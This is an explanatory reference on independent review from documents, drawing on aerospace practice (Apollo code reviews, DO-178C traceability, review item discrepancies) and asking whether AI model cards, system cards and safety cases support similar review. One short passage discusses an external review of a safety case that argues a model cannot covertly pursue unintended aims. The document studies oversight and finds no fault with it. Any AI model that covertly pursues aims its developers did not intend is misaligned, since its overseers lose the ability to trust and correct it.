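# Independent review from documents: aerospace practice and AI model cards, system cards and risk reports

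## What independent review from documents means

Independent review is the examination of a design or a safety claim by people who did not produce it and do not answer to those who did. In aerospace, much of this review consists of reading documents. Engineers write down what a system must do, how they built it and why they think it is safe, and outsiders check the account before the system flies. AI developers now publish documents about their models too, but people disagree about whether outsiders could use them to review an AI system in the same way.

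The Apollo programme left a good record of such reading. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the software for the spacecraft's guidance computers, and NASA hired a second contractor, TRW, to review it. TRW's *Questionable Items in Luminary 185 Listing* (1970) lists what TRW found in one pass through the lunar module's printed code, five days after the listing arrived. The specification gave a starting value of 5509.5 feet per second for a speed that the program also displayed to the crew, but the constant in the code worked out at 5509.3. On another page, two instructions were in the wrong order. The program read a word of status flags before blocking interruptions, so another routine could change the flags in between and lose its change. Nine days earlier, TRW had written comments on MIT's design document. One entry in that document said that a computer restart cleared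 nearly all of a set of autopilot flags, which TRW noted "could cause some drastic behavior", but another section showed that a restart cleared only one.

Air & Space's *Practicing Safe Software* describes the methods of John Norton, TRW's reader. Norton worked line by line, turning the code back into the equations it told the computer to solve. Margaret Hamilton, who directed MIT's onboard programming, recalled that he found more errors by scanning the code than all the testing did, even though MIT put the software through six levels of tests. She was speaking from memory, with no count to support the comparison. Norton also missed a serious error in 1962, when he had final responsibility for approving the guidance software for Mariner 1, a probe bound for Venus. The written equations lacked a bar over one symbol, which meant an average. When a radar failed during launch, the omission made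 the computer steer the rocket erratically, and the range safety officer destroyed it.

### Review, testing, verification and audit

Testing means running a system and comparing what it does with what it should do. Review means reading an account of the system and reasoning about it. Verification is a goal that engineers may pursue by testing, analysis or reading. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 assessment of Space Shuttle software, defines verification as proving that software corresponds to its specification, and validation as proving that it meets its operational goals. An audit checks whether people followed the required procedure and kept the required records.

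The 5509.3 figure shows how testing, verification, validation and auditing differ. A tester might notice it on the display during a simulated flight. Someone verifying the program compares it with the specified 5509.5, and someone validating the program asks whether 5509.5 is the right speed. An auditor asks whether the right person authorised the constant, and could find the paperwork in order even though the number is wrong.

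The terms for independent checking have varied. An Apollo software plan in the archive of the NASA Office of Logic Design used "verification" only for a demonstration made independently of the software contractor, and "qualification" for the same demonstration made by the contractor. The later term, "independent verification and validation", makes the independence explicit. NASA's *SWE-141* requires program managers to arrange such work for the agency's top category of projects.

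### Three kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. NASA's software handbook and IEEE 1012 therefore distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence. IEEE 1012 is the verification standard that NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) cites for definitions. The National Academies committee explains most fully why each kind of independence matters.

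Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. People who share the developers' assumptions tend to overlook the same errors. The committee also says reviewers should use their own tools, such as compilers and simulators, or test shared ones separately, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software.

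Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a different organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how, when, and which problems to pursue. They should also report to the developers and senior management at the same time, so that nobody can withhold a finding. TRW had only some of this independence. Its November 1970 list leaves out problems introduced since an earlier version of the program, because NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center objected to comments on programs before their formal release.

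Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the review budget. Otherwise a project under pressure can divert the money, or let the reviewers know that it might. Tom Freitag and Bernardo Higuera, writing in the Aerospace Corporation's magazine Crosslink in 2007, recount how the US Air Force largely dropped independent launch reviews in the mid-1990s to save money. After several launch failures, the Air Force formally restored the reviews in 2001, with a permanent team, an annual budget and more direct access to its leadership. This sequence suggests that the missing reviews caused the failures but does not prove it, and the account comes from a magazine whose publisher supplies the technical leadership for such teams.

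Independence comes in degrees. The committee puts the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, at one end of the range, and checkers who report to the same managers as the developers at the other. NASA's arrangements for the Shuttle fell in between. The safety office at Johnson Space Center did not report to the Shuttle programme but drew part of its funding from it. *A Study of Technical Engineering Peer Reviews at NASA* (Chao, 2003) also found that projects paid for their own design reviews. A safety team inside an AI company would count as what the committee calls internal verification, in which reviewers answer to a different manager from the developers but are still subject to the firm's culture and its need for profit.

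But more separation is not always better. The Air Force told the committee that the further reviewers are from the daily work, the later their findings arrive.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Aerospace engineers rely on documents partly because they cannot test the most critical functions for long enough to trust them. Some equipment on civil aircraft must have a failure rate below one per billion hours, and Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to demonstrate that reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

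They take a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, and assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate. The mean time to failure is then

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If testers run n copies at once and replace any copy that fails, the expected wait for r failures is D = μr/n, where μ is the mean time to failure of one copy. The target here works out at 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, so the expected wait for the first failure with one copy is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Ten copies shorten the wait to 114,155 years and ten thousand copies to 114 years. Even for the easier requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten copies would need more than 11,000 years. A real test would have to run longer, because a single failure is far too little data for a sound estimate.

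Even if no failures occur, testing takes too long to show that a system meets the target. A system that just misses it, failing at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, has a probability of e^(−t/10⁹) of running for t hours without failure. That probability falls to 5 per cent only after about three billion hours.

Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to examine whether fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward would work better. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Slow systems are a partial exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes 1.32 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so running each one in a tenth of a second would save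 no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability society asks of critical software often exceeds what anyone can demonstrate. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the rule for marking answers right or wrong is correct.

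So regulators also look at how a developer specified, built and checked the software, and for that they need documents. The arithmetic shows that testing falls short, but not that reading documents makes up the difference. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recalled their paraphrase of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time: the standard demands a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it, and so regulators accept some other, insufficient method. Some readers called that a caricature, and others used the same arithmetic to defend the standard. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that engineers had collected little hard evidence on how well recommended practices work. Norton's lists are good evidence that a careful reader finds faults, including some that tests could easily miss, but nobody can convert them into a failure rate.

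### Five conditions of review

The five conditions below are this reference's working test of whether a document offers enough for an outsider to review anything from it. No standard lists them in this form, but each has a source in engineering practice.

1. The author must commit to definite claims. TRW could object to 5509.3 only because the specification said 5509.5. Had MIT promised "an appropriate initial velocity", there would have been nothing to find.

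2. An outsider can reconstruct the decision and its reasons. The compilers of *Programmed Guidance Equations for Colossus 2*, a handbook to the Apollo command module's program, warned that MIT had supplied no complete set of equations to check theirs against. They could work out from the code what the program computed, but had no full statement of what MIT had meant it to compute.

3. Each claim leads to its evidence. Engineers call the recorded links between a requirement and the design, test and result that bear on it traceability. In May 1970 TRW's *Comments on Compatibility of Luminary 163 Program with MSC-approved PCRs* (1970) used such records to show that the program did not match changes NASA had authorised. In a case that Crosslink describes, a manufacturer had installed a rocket nozzle after someone dropped it, and had an analysis to justify doing so. Reviewers read the analysis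 and saw that it ignored dynamic loads. A bare statement that engineers had cleared the nozzle would have told them nothing.

4. Reviewers' objections go on record and get an answer. TRW reported a wrong scaling constant in November 1969. Six months later, in *Erroneous N60 R1 Scaling in Luminary 163* (1970), it had to report that the error was still there and that a related constant was now too large by a factor of roughly 13,500. Formal NASA reviews guard against this. In the standard checklist that Chao reproduces, an official called the "responsible individual" accepts each request for action as an action item or an advisory, or rejects it. The review board's chair and selected members later review the closure of the action items.

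5. An unanswered objection can hold up the decision. The clearest example comes from civil engineering. In 1940 David Glenn, a field engineer for the US Public Works Administration, reported design faults in the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge and refused to recommend accepting it. The agency accepted it anyway, and the bridge collapsed that November. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* adds that the agency fired Glenn two weeks after the story reached the newspapers. His objection was definite and on paper, but it had no power to stop anything.

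### The documents AI developers publish

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. Most follow a template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, but *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, shows how loosely they follow it. Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of public data.

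A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with an AI release. It covers capability tests, safety tests and safeguards. The term once meant only an explanation of how several models work together on one task. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, calls model cards and system cards largely descriptive because they explain how developers trained or tested a system but don't specify how it must behave in use.

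A risk report is a developer's written argument about the level of catastrophic risk from its models. It often covers several models at once, including their use inside the company. Anthropic has written such reports, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The form comes from older safety-critical industries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reviews a safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

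Some organizations think these documents already support review. The Association for Computing Machinery told NTIA that they let experts understand models and evaluate their impacts, and Mozilla said they give regulators a starting point for investigations. Barrett and colleagues provide better evidence because they tried reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case. Six people working about a day a week for three months, with little help from the company, found problems that affected what the safety case could support. They also had to supply their own definition of "severe harm", and could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

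Others regard the documents as public relations. NTIA cites the phrase "transparency theater", which the legal scholar Evelyn Douek used for online platforms' reports. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes many system cards as too high-level to act on, and others as incomplete or too hard for outside auditors to understand. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports that AI documentation covers performance extensively and risk only briefly. These gaps do not reveal a motive because, as NTIA observes, a reader often cannot tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it.

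The most sceptical view is that no document could make independent review possible for a system that learns. Norton could turn code back into equations because a programmer had written every line for a purpose. Training sets the numbers inside a neural network automatically, and nobody wrote down beforehand what each should do. Butler and Finelli call software correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and a general-purpose model has no specification complete enough for that. A developer can respond by making a narrower claim. Google DeepMind's argument concerns what its model is unable to do, which an outsider can examine without knowing what each number is for. But the evidence comes largely from tests on stand-in tasks, so the limits of testing still apply. For each of the five conditions that AI documents fail, much then depends on whether developers left something out or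 nobody yet knows what to write.

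## Writing a design document that an outsider can check

Developers of airborne software can work from a standard list of what to write. DO-178C, published in 2011 as the successor to DO-178B, lists 22 items that a software project produces, from plans to test results and the code itself. Two companion standards, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, cover the aircraft and its systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way of showing that software meets its regulations. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow every part that applies.

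### The documents in order

Following ARP4754B, engineers first turn what the aircraft must do into requirements on each system, and then on its hardware and software. Following ARP4761A, they work out what would happen if each function stopped, or went wrong without anyone noticing. They grade each failure by severity and justify the grade, so an outsider can dispute it before anyone has written any code. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet Level A, the strictest in DO-178C, while Level D covers software whose failure would have only minor effects.

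The software team then writes its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which commits the team to a software level, a set of objectives and the work it will do to meet them. Four more plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Three standards set the team's own rules for requirements, design and code.

High-level software requirements state what the software must do, as seen from the rest of the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Some requirements, which DO-178C calls derived requirements, come from a design choice and correspond to nothing at the level above. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, developers must give the reason for each derived high-level requirement and send the requirement to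 the people assessing the safety of the whole system. Otherwise a programmer's sensible choice could create a hazard that the safety assessors never considered.

The design description specifies the software's structure and low-level requirements, and the test cases specify the expected result before anyone runs the test. If the actual result differs, someone has to open a problem report with enough detail for others to judge the effect on safety.

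At the end, the developers write a Software Accomplishment Summary. *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003), a NASA contractor's report on the older DO-178B, describes what the summary contains. The developers declare where they departed from their original plan, summarise every problem report still open, and state that they have complied with the standard. A separate configuration index identifies the exact version of the software that the summary covers.

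DO-178C requires developers to send the regulator only three of the 22 items: the certification plan, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary. But the FAA expects them to produce any of the others on request, so its engineers can start from a sentence in the summary and ask for the test result behind it. The amount of documentation also depends on how serious a failure would be. For Level D software, developers do not have to meet the objectives on low-level requirements or source code.

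The standard does not explain why producing these documents should make software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway (2015) set out to reconstruct the argument that the standard's committee had left implicit.

### One requirement from hazard to test

With traceability, a reviewer can start from a requirement and check that someone designed, coded and tested it, or start from a line of code and check that it has a reason to exist. The FAA guide calls code that traces to no requirement "extraneous", and developers have to find it and deal with it. DO-178C also requires developers to hand over the trace links as a separate item, whereas DO-178B left them among the verification records.

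Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Most of them work at GE Aerospace, and they wrote the study for the FAA, though it is not FAA policy. In their hypothetical aircraft, cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. For each camera, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends the autopilot steering instructions. The networks raise separate problems, but the flight management system is ordinary software, and one of its requirements illustrates a normal trace.

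The trace starts with a hazard, incorrect steering during landing, which Paul and colleagues grade as catastrophic. One possible cause is misleading position data from the three cameras taken together. They therefore require the flight management system to "announce a lateral position determination failure" when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The trace for this imaginary aircraft ends there, but on a real project it would continue to a low-level requirement for comparing the inputs, the code that does so, a test that feeds in three conflicting positions, and the recorded result.

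### Rewriting a vague requirement

The requirement seems clear until someone tries to write the test. Paul and colleagues offer it only as a simple illustration, but a reviewer of a real system would have several questions:

- How far apart must two estimates be before they disagree? Position is in metres and heading is in degrees, so does a difference in either one count?
- How long is a cycle? An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten cycles if there are 20 cycles a second, and 300 metres if there is only one.
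- What if two estimates happen to agree on the ninth cycle? The count would start again, and an intermittent fault could continue without any announcement.
- What if one camera delivers no estimate?
- Who hears the announcement? One version of the system lands with no human supervising it, so the aircraft itself has to do something.

Here is a version that settles these questions. The numbers are invented, but they show the kind of commitment a reviewer needs.

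| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | During the landing roll, the flight management system shall compare the three estimates every 50 ± 2 milliseconds. Two estimates agree if they differ by no more than 1.0 metre and no more than 1.5 degrees. A missing estimate agrees with nothing. When no two estimates agree in 8 of the last 10 comparisons, the system shall, within 80 milliseconds, alert any crew and command the autopilot to hold the last accepted heading and brake to a stop. |
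| Reason | The system responds to a persistent fault within 0.5 seconds (8 × 52 + 80 = 496 milliseconds). At 30 metres per second and 3 degrees off course, the aircraft drifts 30 × sin 3° × 0.5 ≈ 0.8 metres in that time. The safety assessment allows 2 metres. |
| Rejected alternative | Ten consecutive disagreements. One chance agreement would restart the count. |
| Hazard | Misleading position data during landing (catastrophic) |
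| Test | With equal headings, positions of 0, 0.9 and 1.8 metres produce no response. Positions of 0, 1.1 and 2.2 metres produce one within 0.5 seconds. |

A reviewer can now argue that 3 degrees is too optimistic or repeat the calculation for a faster aircraft, neither of which was possible with the original wording.

The new wording also shows which other tests the software needs. The system responds only if the first and second estimates disagree, the second and third disagree, and the first and third disagree. For Level A software, developers must show that each of these conditions can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* gives the minimum as N + 1 tests for N conditions, so four here. In one test every pair disagrees, and in each of the other three a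 different pair agrees. If the programmer forgot to compare the first estimate with the third, the software would still pass a test where all three estimates match and another where all three conflict, but it would fail a test where only the first and third agree.

### Documenting a design as if it had been rational

Designers rarely start with a hazard and reason their way to a figure like 50 milliseconds, although the finished table gives that impression. Parnas and Clements (1986) argue in *A Rational Design Process* that no project has ever gone that way. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers discover important details halfway through. They also bring in favourite ideas from earlier projects, or reuse old software to save money.

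Parnas and Clements recommend that designers fake an ideal design process. Designers should try to follow the process but, whatever actually happens, produce the documents it would have produced. They compare designers to mathematicians, who publish a polished proof rather than the messy one they found first, because readers care about whether the theorem is true.

In Parnas and Clements's method, no decision counts as made until it is in the documents. Before writing a document, the designers decide which questions it must answer. Each fact has only one place, and if the designers lack a fact, they mark the gap there. They record every alternative they considered and why they rejected it. They also specify what the system should do when it cannot meet its requirements, such as when a camera estimate is missing. Parnas and Clements say most projects leave this to the programmer.

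They also explain why outsiders find documents written at the end of a project hard to follow. By then, the writers have lived with the major decisions for so long that they take them for granted, and they write down the small details they are afraid of forgetting instead.

The drawback of this advice for an independent reviewer is that a tidied document gives the best reasons for a design, which may not be the reasons its designers had. This is usually harmless, since a reviewer can judge whether a reason is good enough without knowing when someone thought of it. But the reviewer may want to know whether money or a deadline settled the question, and a rationalised account is likely to leave that out. Paul and colleagues were more open about how they chose their example, publishing the scoring scheme they used to pick it from four candidates. Suitability for publication had a weight of nine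 and safety criticality a weight of one. Under DO-178C, developers keep problem reports and change records alongside the finished design, which partly makes up for what a tidied document leaves out.

The best evidence for the method comes from the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft. In 1978 Parnas and three colleagues wrote a requirements document for its software to demonstrate the approach. Parnas and Clements report that, years later, the organisation testing the software still relied on the document to choose its tests, and engineers planning a change used it to describe what could and could not change. Other engineers later extended the method and used it to specify the C-130J transport aircraft. This shows that people found the document useful, but not that it reduced faults in the software, and the report of its success comes from people who helped create the method.

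### What makes a writer be clear

Writing a design out in full sentences does not always force the author to think it through, although people often claim it does. The original camera requirement is a complete sentence, and it still left at least five questions open.

Parnas and Clements criticise software documents for "boring prose", which takes many words to express what a formula or diagram could show at a glance. Readers stop paying attention and miss errors. Parnas and Clements instead build a requirements document around mathematical functions, set out as tables. Each table gives the value of one output for every relevant state of the world. They first describe an ideal system and then state how far the real one may deviate from it.

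Even the rewritten camera requirement has a gap that such a table exposes. The output here is the position that the aircraft should steer by:

| Pairs of estimates that agree | Position to steer by |
|---|---|
| Three | The middle estimate |
| Two | ? |
| One | The average of the agreeing pair |
| None | The last accepted position |

The row for two pairs can occur, although it looks impossible. "Agree" means within a metre, so with positions of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 metres, the first estimate agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first does not agree with the third. The rewritten requirement left out this case, and it never stated which position to use in any of the four cases. Both omissions were easy to miss in the sentences, but the table left a cell that somebody had to fill.

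Tables are a poor way to record reasons, though, such as why ten consecutive disagreements was the wrong rule. Parnas and Clements themselves want a written explanation for each rejected alternative. Critics later made a related complaint that reasoning was lost when NASA used slides in place of technical papers.

Perhaps the required field matters more than the notation. A program can find an empty field or a broken link, whether the field is in a document or in an engineering model that replaces it. Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, using 225 invented spacecraft requirements in six documents. Their program found six requirements that cited no parent, three that cited a nonexistent parent, and all four duplicated identifiers. But such a program cannot tell whether an entry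 is any good. The machine-readable format that Paul and colleagues use has a rationale field that accepts any text, so "for safety" would pass.

Vagueness is much harder to detect than a missing link. Ben Slimene and colleagues had five language models look for ambiguous requirements, meaning those where a reader would have to ask what counts as acceptable. They compared the answers with labels that a human expert and another language model, GPT-5, had assigned separately and then reconciled. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on ambiguous and on clear requirements, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. DeepSeek's model missed 15 ambiguous requirements and wrongly flagged 31 clear ones, while Meta's Llama missed 60 and wrongly flagged 5.

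The judges also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.7 and 0.8 on the communications requirements but only 0.4 to 0.5 on the system and software requirements. A rule that requirements must be unambiguous is hard to enforce because competent readers disagree about which ones are ambiguous.

The models did best on the power and electrical requirements, and Ben Slimene and colleagues think this is probably because those contain more units and numerical limits. That is slight evidence for Parnas's view. But the experiment measured how well readers find faults in finished text. To settle the dispute over notation, someone would have to ask engineers to specify the same system in prose and in tables, and count the mistakes in each.

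The A-7 example suggests that the reader matters at least as much as the format. A blank field shows that information is missing, but it takes a reader who needs the document for a job to show that the information present is inadequate. Parnas and Clements argue that most documentation is poor because people write it for a bureaucrat and do not expect anyone to use it. Testers needed the A-7 document to do their jobs. Parnas and David Weiss extended the idea with active design reviews, in which reviewers have to use the document to answer questions. The gaps in the camera requirement also appeared when someone tried to write a test from it.

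### When no line of code matches a requirement

A programmer could write the code that compares the three cameras' estimates, and a reviewer could trace each line to the requirement. Nobody can do this for the neural networks that produce the estimates. The network that Paul and colleagues use is tiny by current standards, with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 artificial neurons and two outputs. It receives a greyscale picture of the runway that another program has shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Even so, a reviewer cannot trace the task of finding the centreline to any particular connection between the neurons. Coverage tests do not help much either, because processing a single picture runs essentially every line of the program that executes the network.

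So the trace leads to the training data instead. As before, it starts from incorrect steering and passes through misleading position data, but it then reaches a failure of the network itself, such as a wrong answer when an image is slightly tilted or noisy. To address this failure, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output under foreseeable conditions. A reviewer could compare the data with a list of variations, but that would establish only what the training data covered, not how the network behaves. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave an analysis of its quality outside their study.

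Their larger argument does not depend on tracing requirements to parts of the network. It uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis of an alternative to DO-178C for software that existing standards do not suit. Holloway, who had reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, published the definitions in 2019. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have specified is correct and complete, compared with the behaviour that people want.
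- **Correctness:** the product does what the developers specified, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specified behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues break each property into premises that need separate evidence. To establish intent, developers must show that the requirements are complete and verifiable, and that the training data suits the conditions the aircraft will meet. A filter in front of the network must also reject images unlike those in the training data.

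To demonstrate correctness, developers must show that they trained the network properly and that it meets its requirements on a separate set of data. The people who train the network should not know what is in that set, or they could tune the network to it. The people who run the final checks should not see the training data.

Innocuity is the hardest of the three. With ordinary software, developers can search for code that no requirement explains. Paul and colleagues see no general way to do that with a network, so they work from a list of possible failures. They argue that no part of the network can cause an unacceptable outcome if the safety assessment has identified every way the network could contribute to one, and each is covered by a requirement on the network component or on the system that receives its output. The argument holds only if the list is complete. In a footnote, they accept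 that this is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world, and they describe their own list as not exhaustive.

The network can also give a wrong answer to a normal image that it has not seen before. It cannot detect the mistake, so the design uses three cameras and compares the results. But the comparison only catches disagreement, and three networks trained on similar images could all make the same mistake. The flight management system would then follow them off the centreline without an alert.

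The test results make this a practical worry. All the images came from a flight simulator, with one type of aircraft on one runway and a single camera on the right wing. After training on 179,327 images covering four conditions, the network had an average error score of 2.7 in overcast conditions, 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. Darkness affects all three cameras at once. Training on all four conditions did help, since a network trained only on morning images scored 103.4 at night.

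A reader would find it hard to tell whether 15.7 is acceptable. The score combines the squared errors in position and heading, so it cannot be converted into metres from the centreline. The study also gives no limit to compare it with. Its system requirement calls for the angle between the aircraft and the runway but sets no accuracy for it, and does not mention the distance from the centreline. A reviewer could have raised the same problems with conventional software, since they do not arise because neural networks are hard to interpret. The developers of a real system could fix them by specifying the acceptable error in the angle and in the distance.

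Other gaps are harder to close. Paul and colleagues still lack most of the evidence for their argument's premises, and they say they cannot yet rigorously validate the argument. They do not know how best to define an abnormal image, which the input filter depends on, or how to test efficiently whether a set of images represents the conditions an aircraft will meet. They also ask how to assign a network a probability of failure, as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. Without that probability, engineers cannot show by calculation that the landing system meets the numerical target for a catastrophic hazard.

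## Running the review and closing its findings

Space agencies hold their main reviews just before steps that would be expensive to undo. Chao lists twelve system reviews that NASA may hold over the life of a mission. Four of them show how the questions change as the design becomes harder to alter:

| Review | When it happens | What reviewers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements review | Before engineers choose a design | Are these the right requirements, and which part of the system will meet each one? |
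| Preliminary design review | Before formal design drawings | Is the approach sound enough to work out in detail? |
| Critical design review | Around the completion of a trial build, before much fabrication | Is the design complete enough to code, build and assemble? |
| Flight readiness review | Shortly before flight | Are the system and the people operating it ready? |

Each review has entry conditions. Under NASA's software handbook, a project should answer every finding from the previous review and give participants the technical documents before a system requirements review. An unanswered finding can therefore delay the next review, at least in principle.

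*Design Review Improvement Recommendations* (Covington, Hogan and colleagues, 2015), written by staff of the Aerospace Corporation and five manufacturers, proposes stricter conditions for the critical design review. It says reviewers should have the final documents 30 days ahead, with no requirement still marked "to be determined", and estimates that each specialist needs 60 to 120 hours to read them. A survey of contractors' existing practice drew only two responses, which described no minimum reading time and no rule that reviewers must have relevant experience.

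### From kick-off to decision

European space agencies and their suppliers share a written procedure, *Organization and conduct of reviews* (2008), from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). It separates the people who read the documents from the people who decide what to do about them.

For a whole satellite, the parties might be a directorate of the space agency, which pays, a project team, which manages the work, and a prime contractor, which does it. The directorate appoints a review board. One of its own representatives, independent of the project, must chair the board, though the project may supply a co-chair. The board appoints a review team to do the reading, and the team must include people from the directorate with no direct involvement in the project. The review then runs as follows:

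1. The project confirms that everything the review needs is in place, and the leader of the review team has to agree. If something is missing, the board can change the review's objectives, demand corrections first or postpone it.
2. At a kick-off meeting, the board and the review team hear about the product and the documents.
3. The team reads the documents and writes up each problem or question on a form. It goes through the forms at a coordination meeting and releases them to the contractor.
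4. The contractor answers. The reviewers, project and contractor then meet to agree what to do about each finding and by when. They list any disagreements for the board.
5. The team writes a report, which must include a judgement on whether the documents were adequate.
6. The board endorses or changes the team's recommendations and decides whether the review met its objectives.

The board has limited power over the project. Under the ECSS procedure, it sends recommendations to the project and decides the issues itself only if the directorate has authorized it to. The project also proposes how to run the review and must ensure that the team has enough independent expertise. So whether an unanswered objection can hold up the work depends on what the directorate wrote in the board's mandate.

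### The FAA's four stages of involvement

Aircraft software has its own sequence of reviews. The FAA's *Order 8110.49 Chg 1 Only* set out four, which the industry calls stages of involvement. The reviewers may be FAA staff or people the agency designates.

The first stage covers planning. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, developers need a full set of plans ready for this stage, including the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The second covers development, when reviewers can examine requirements, design and code. Rapita Systems' *SOI #2* warns developers that the authority will probably check whether they followed the process set out in their plan. The third covers verification, including the tests and their results. In the fourth, according to Rapita Systems, reviewers check that the evidence of compliance is complete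 and correct.

The early stages exist because some mistakes take little work to correct in a plan but a great deal in a finished program. For example, if a team plans to use an unsuitable coverage measure, a reviewer who notices at the first stage can save the team from repeating thousands of tests. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of the chapter on these reviews to allow more flexibility in how they are run, but Rapita Systems still presented the four stages as normal practice in 2022.

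The FAA's reviewers sample work that the developer's own staff have already checked. DO-178C sets the number of objectives those staff must meet, and how many they must meet "with independence", according to the worst effect a failure could have:

| Software level | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of failure | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | None |
| Objectives to meet | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 | 0 |
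| Of these, with independence | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, so the main difference between them is who does the checking. At Levels C and D, the only objectives that need independence concern quality assurance, which mostly means auditing whether the team followed its plans and standards, so the programmer can be the only person who checks a Level C program's code against its requirements.

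"Independence" also has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in this reference. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, another toolmaker's guide, summarises the official explanation of the term. Someone other than the developer of an item has to verify it, but that person can work for the same company and report to the same manager. A suitable tool can also take the person's place. For Level A software, the programmer who wrote a piece of code may not write the tests of its low-level requirements, but may write the tests of its high-level ones. This protects against one person misreading a requirement and repeating the mistake in the test, but does little to protect against a manager's pressure to finish quickly.

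Nobody has published a good argument for the particular numbers in the table. Holloway reports that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each belonged at a particular level.

### The review item discrepancy

Reviewers in NASA and European space projects record findings on a form called a review item discrepancy, or RID. ECSS defines a RID as an issue that does not comply with a requirement, an objective of the review or a design goal, though reviewers also use the form to ask questions. Requests for action serve a similar purpose in NASA projects.

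Here is an invented RID with the main fields of the ECSS form. It concerns the gap in the previous section's rewritten camera requirement, which does not cover the case where two pairs of position estimates agree but the third pair does not.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | CDR-017: No steering position when two pairs agree |
| Originator | Guidance specialist, review team |
| Document and place | Flight management system requirements, issue 3, section 4.2, first paragraph |
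| Discrepancy | With equal headings and positions of 0, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, the second estimate agrees with both of the others, but they do not agree with each other. The document does not say which position to steer by. This violates system requirement 12, which calls for a defined steering position throughout the landing roll. |
| Originator's solution | Steer by the middle estimate (0.9 metres). |
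| Classification | Major. One objective of the review is to confirm that the requirements are complete. |
| Supplier's response | We agree that the case is missing. We propose the average of all three (0.7 metres), because the software already calculates averages. |
| Review team's disposition | Accepted with action. Use the middle estimate. If an outer estimate drifts further out, the average moves with it but the middle estimate does not. |
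| Action | Supplier to amend the requirement and add a test with these three positions by 14 March. |
| Close-out reference | Requirements, issue 4, section 4.2; test case 88. Signed by supplier and consumer. |

The originator has to point to an exact place in the document, name what the document violates and suggest a remedy. That makes it hard to submit a vague complaint such as "the camera logic needs more work". The supplier can't easily send a vague answer either, because the reviewers record whether they accept each answer.

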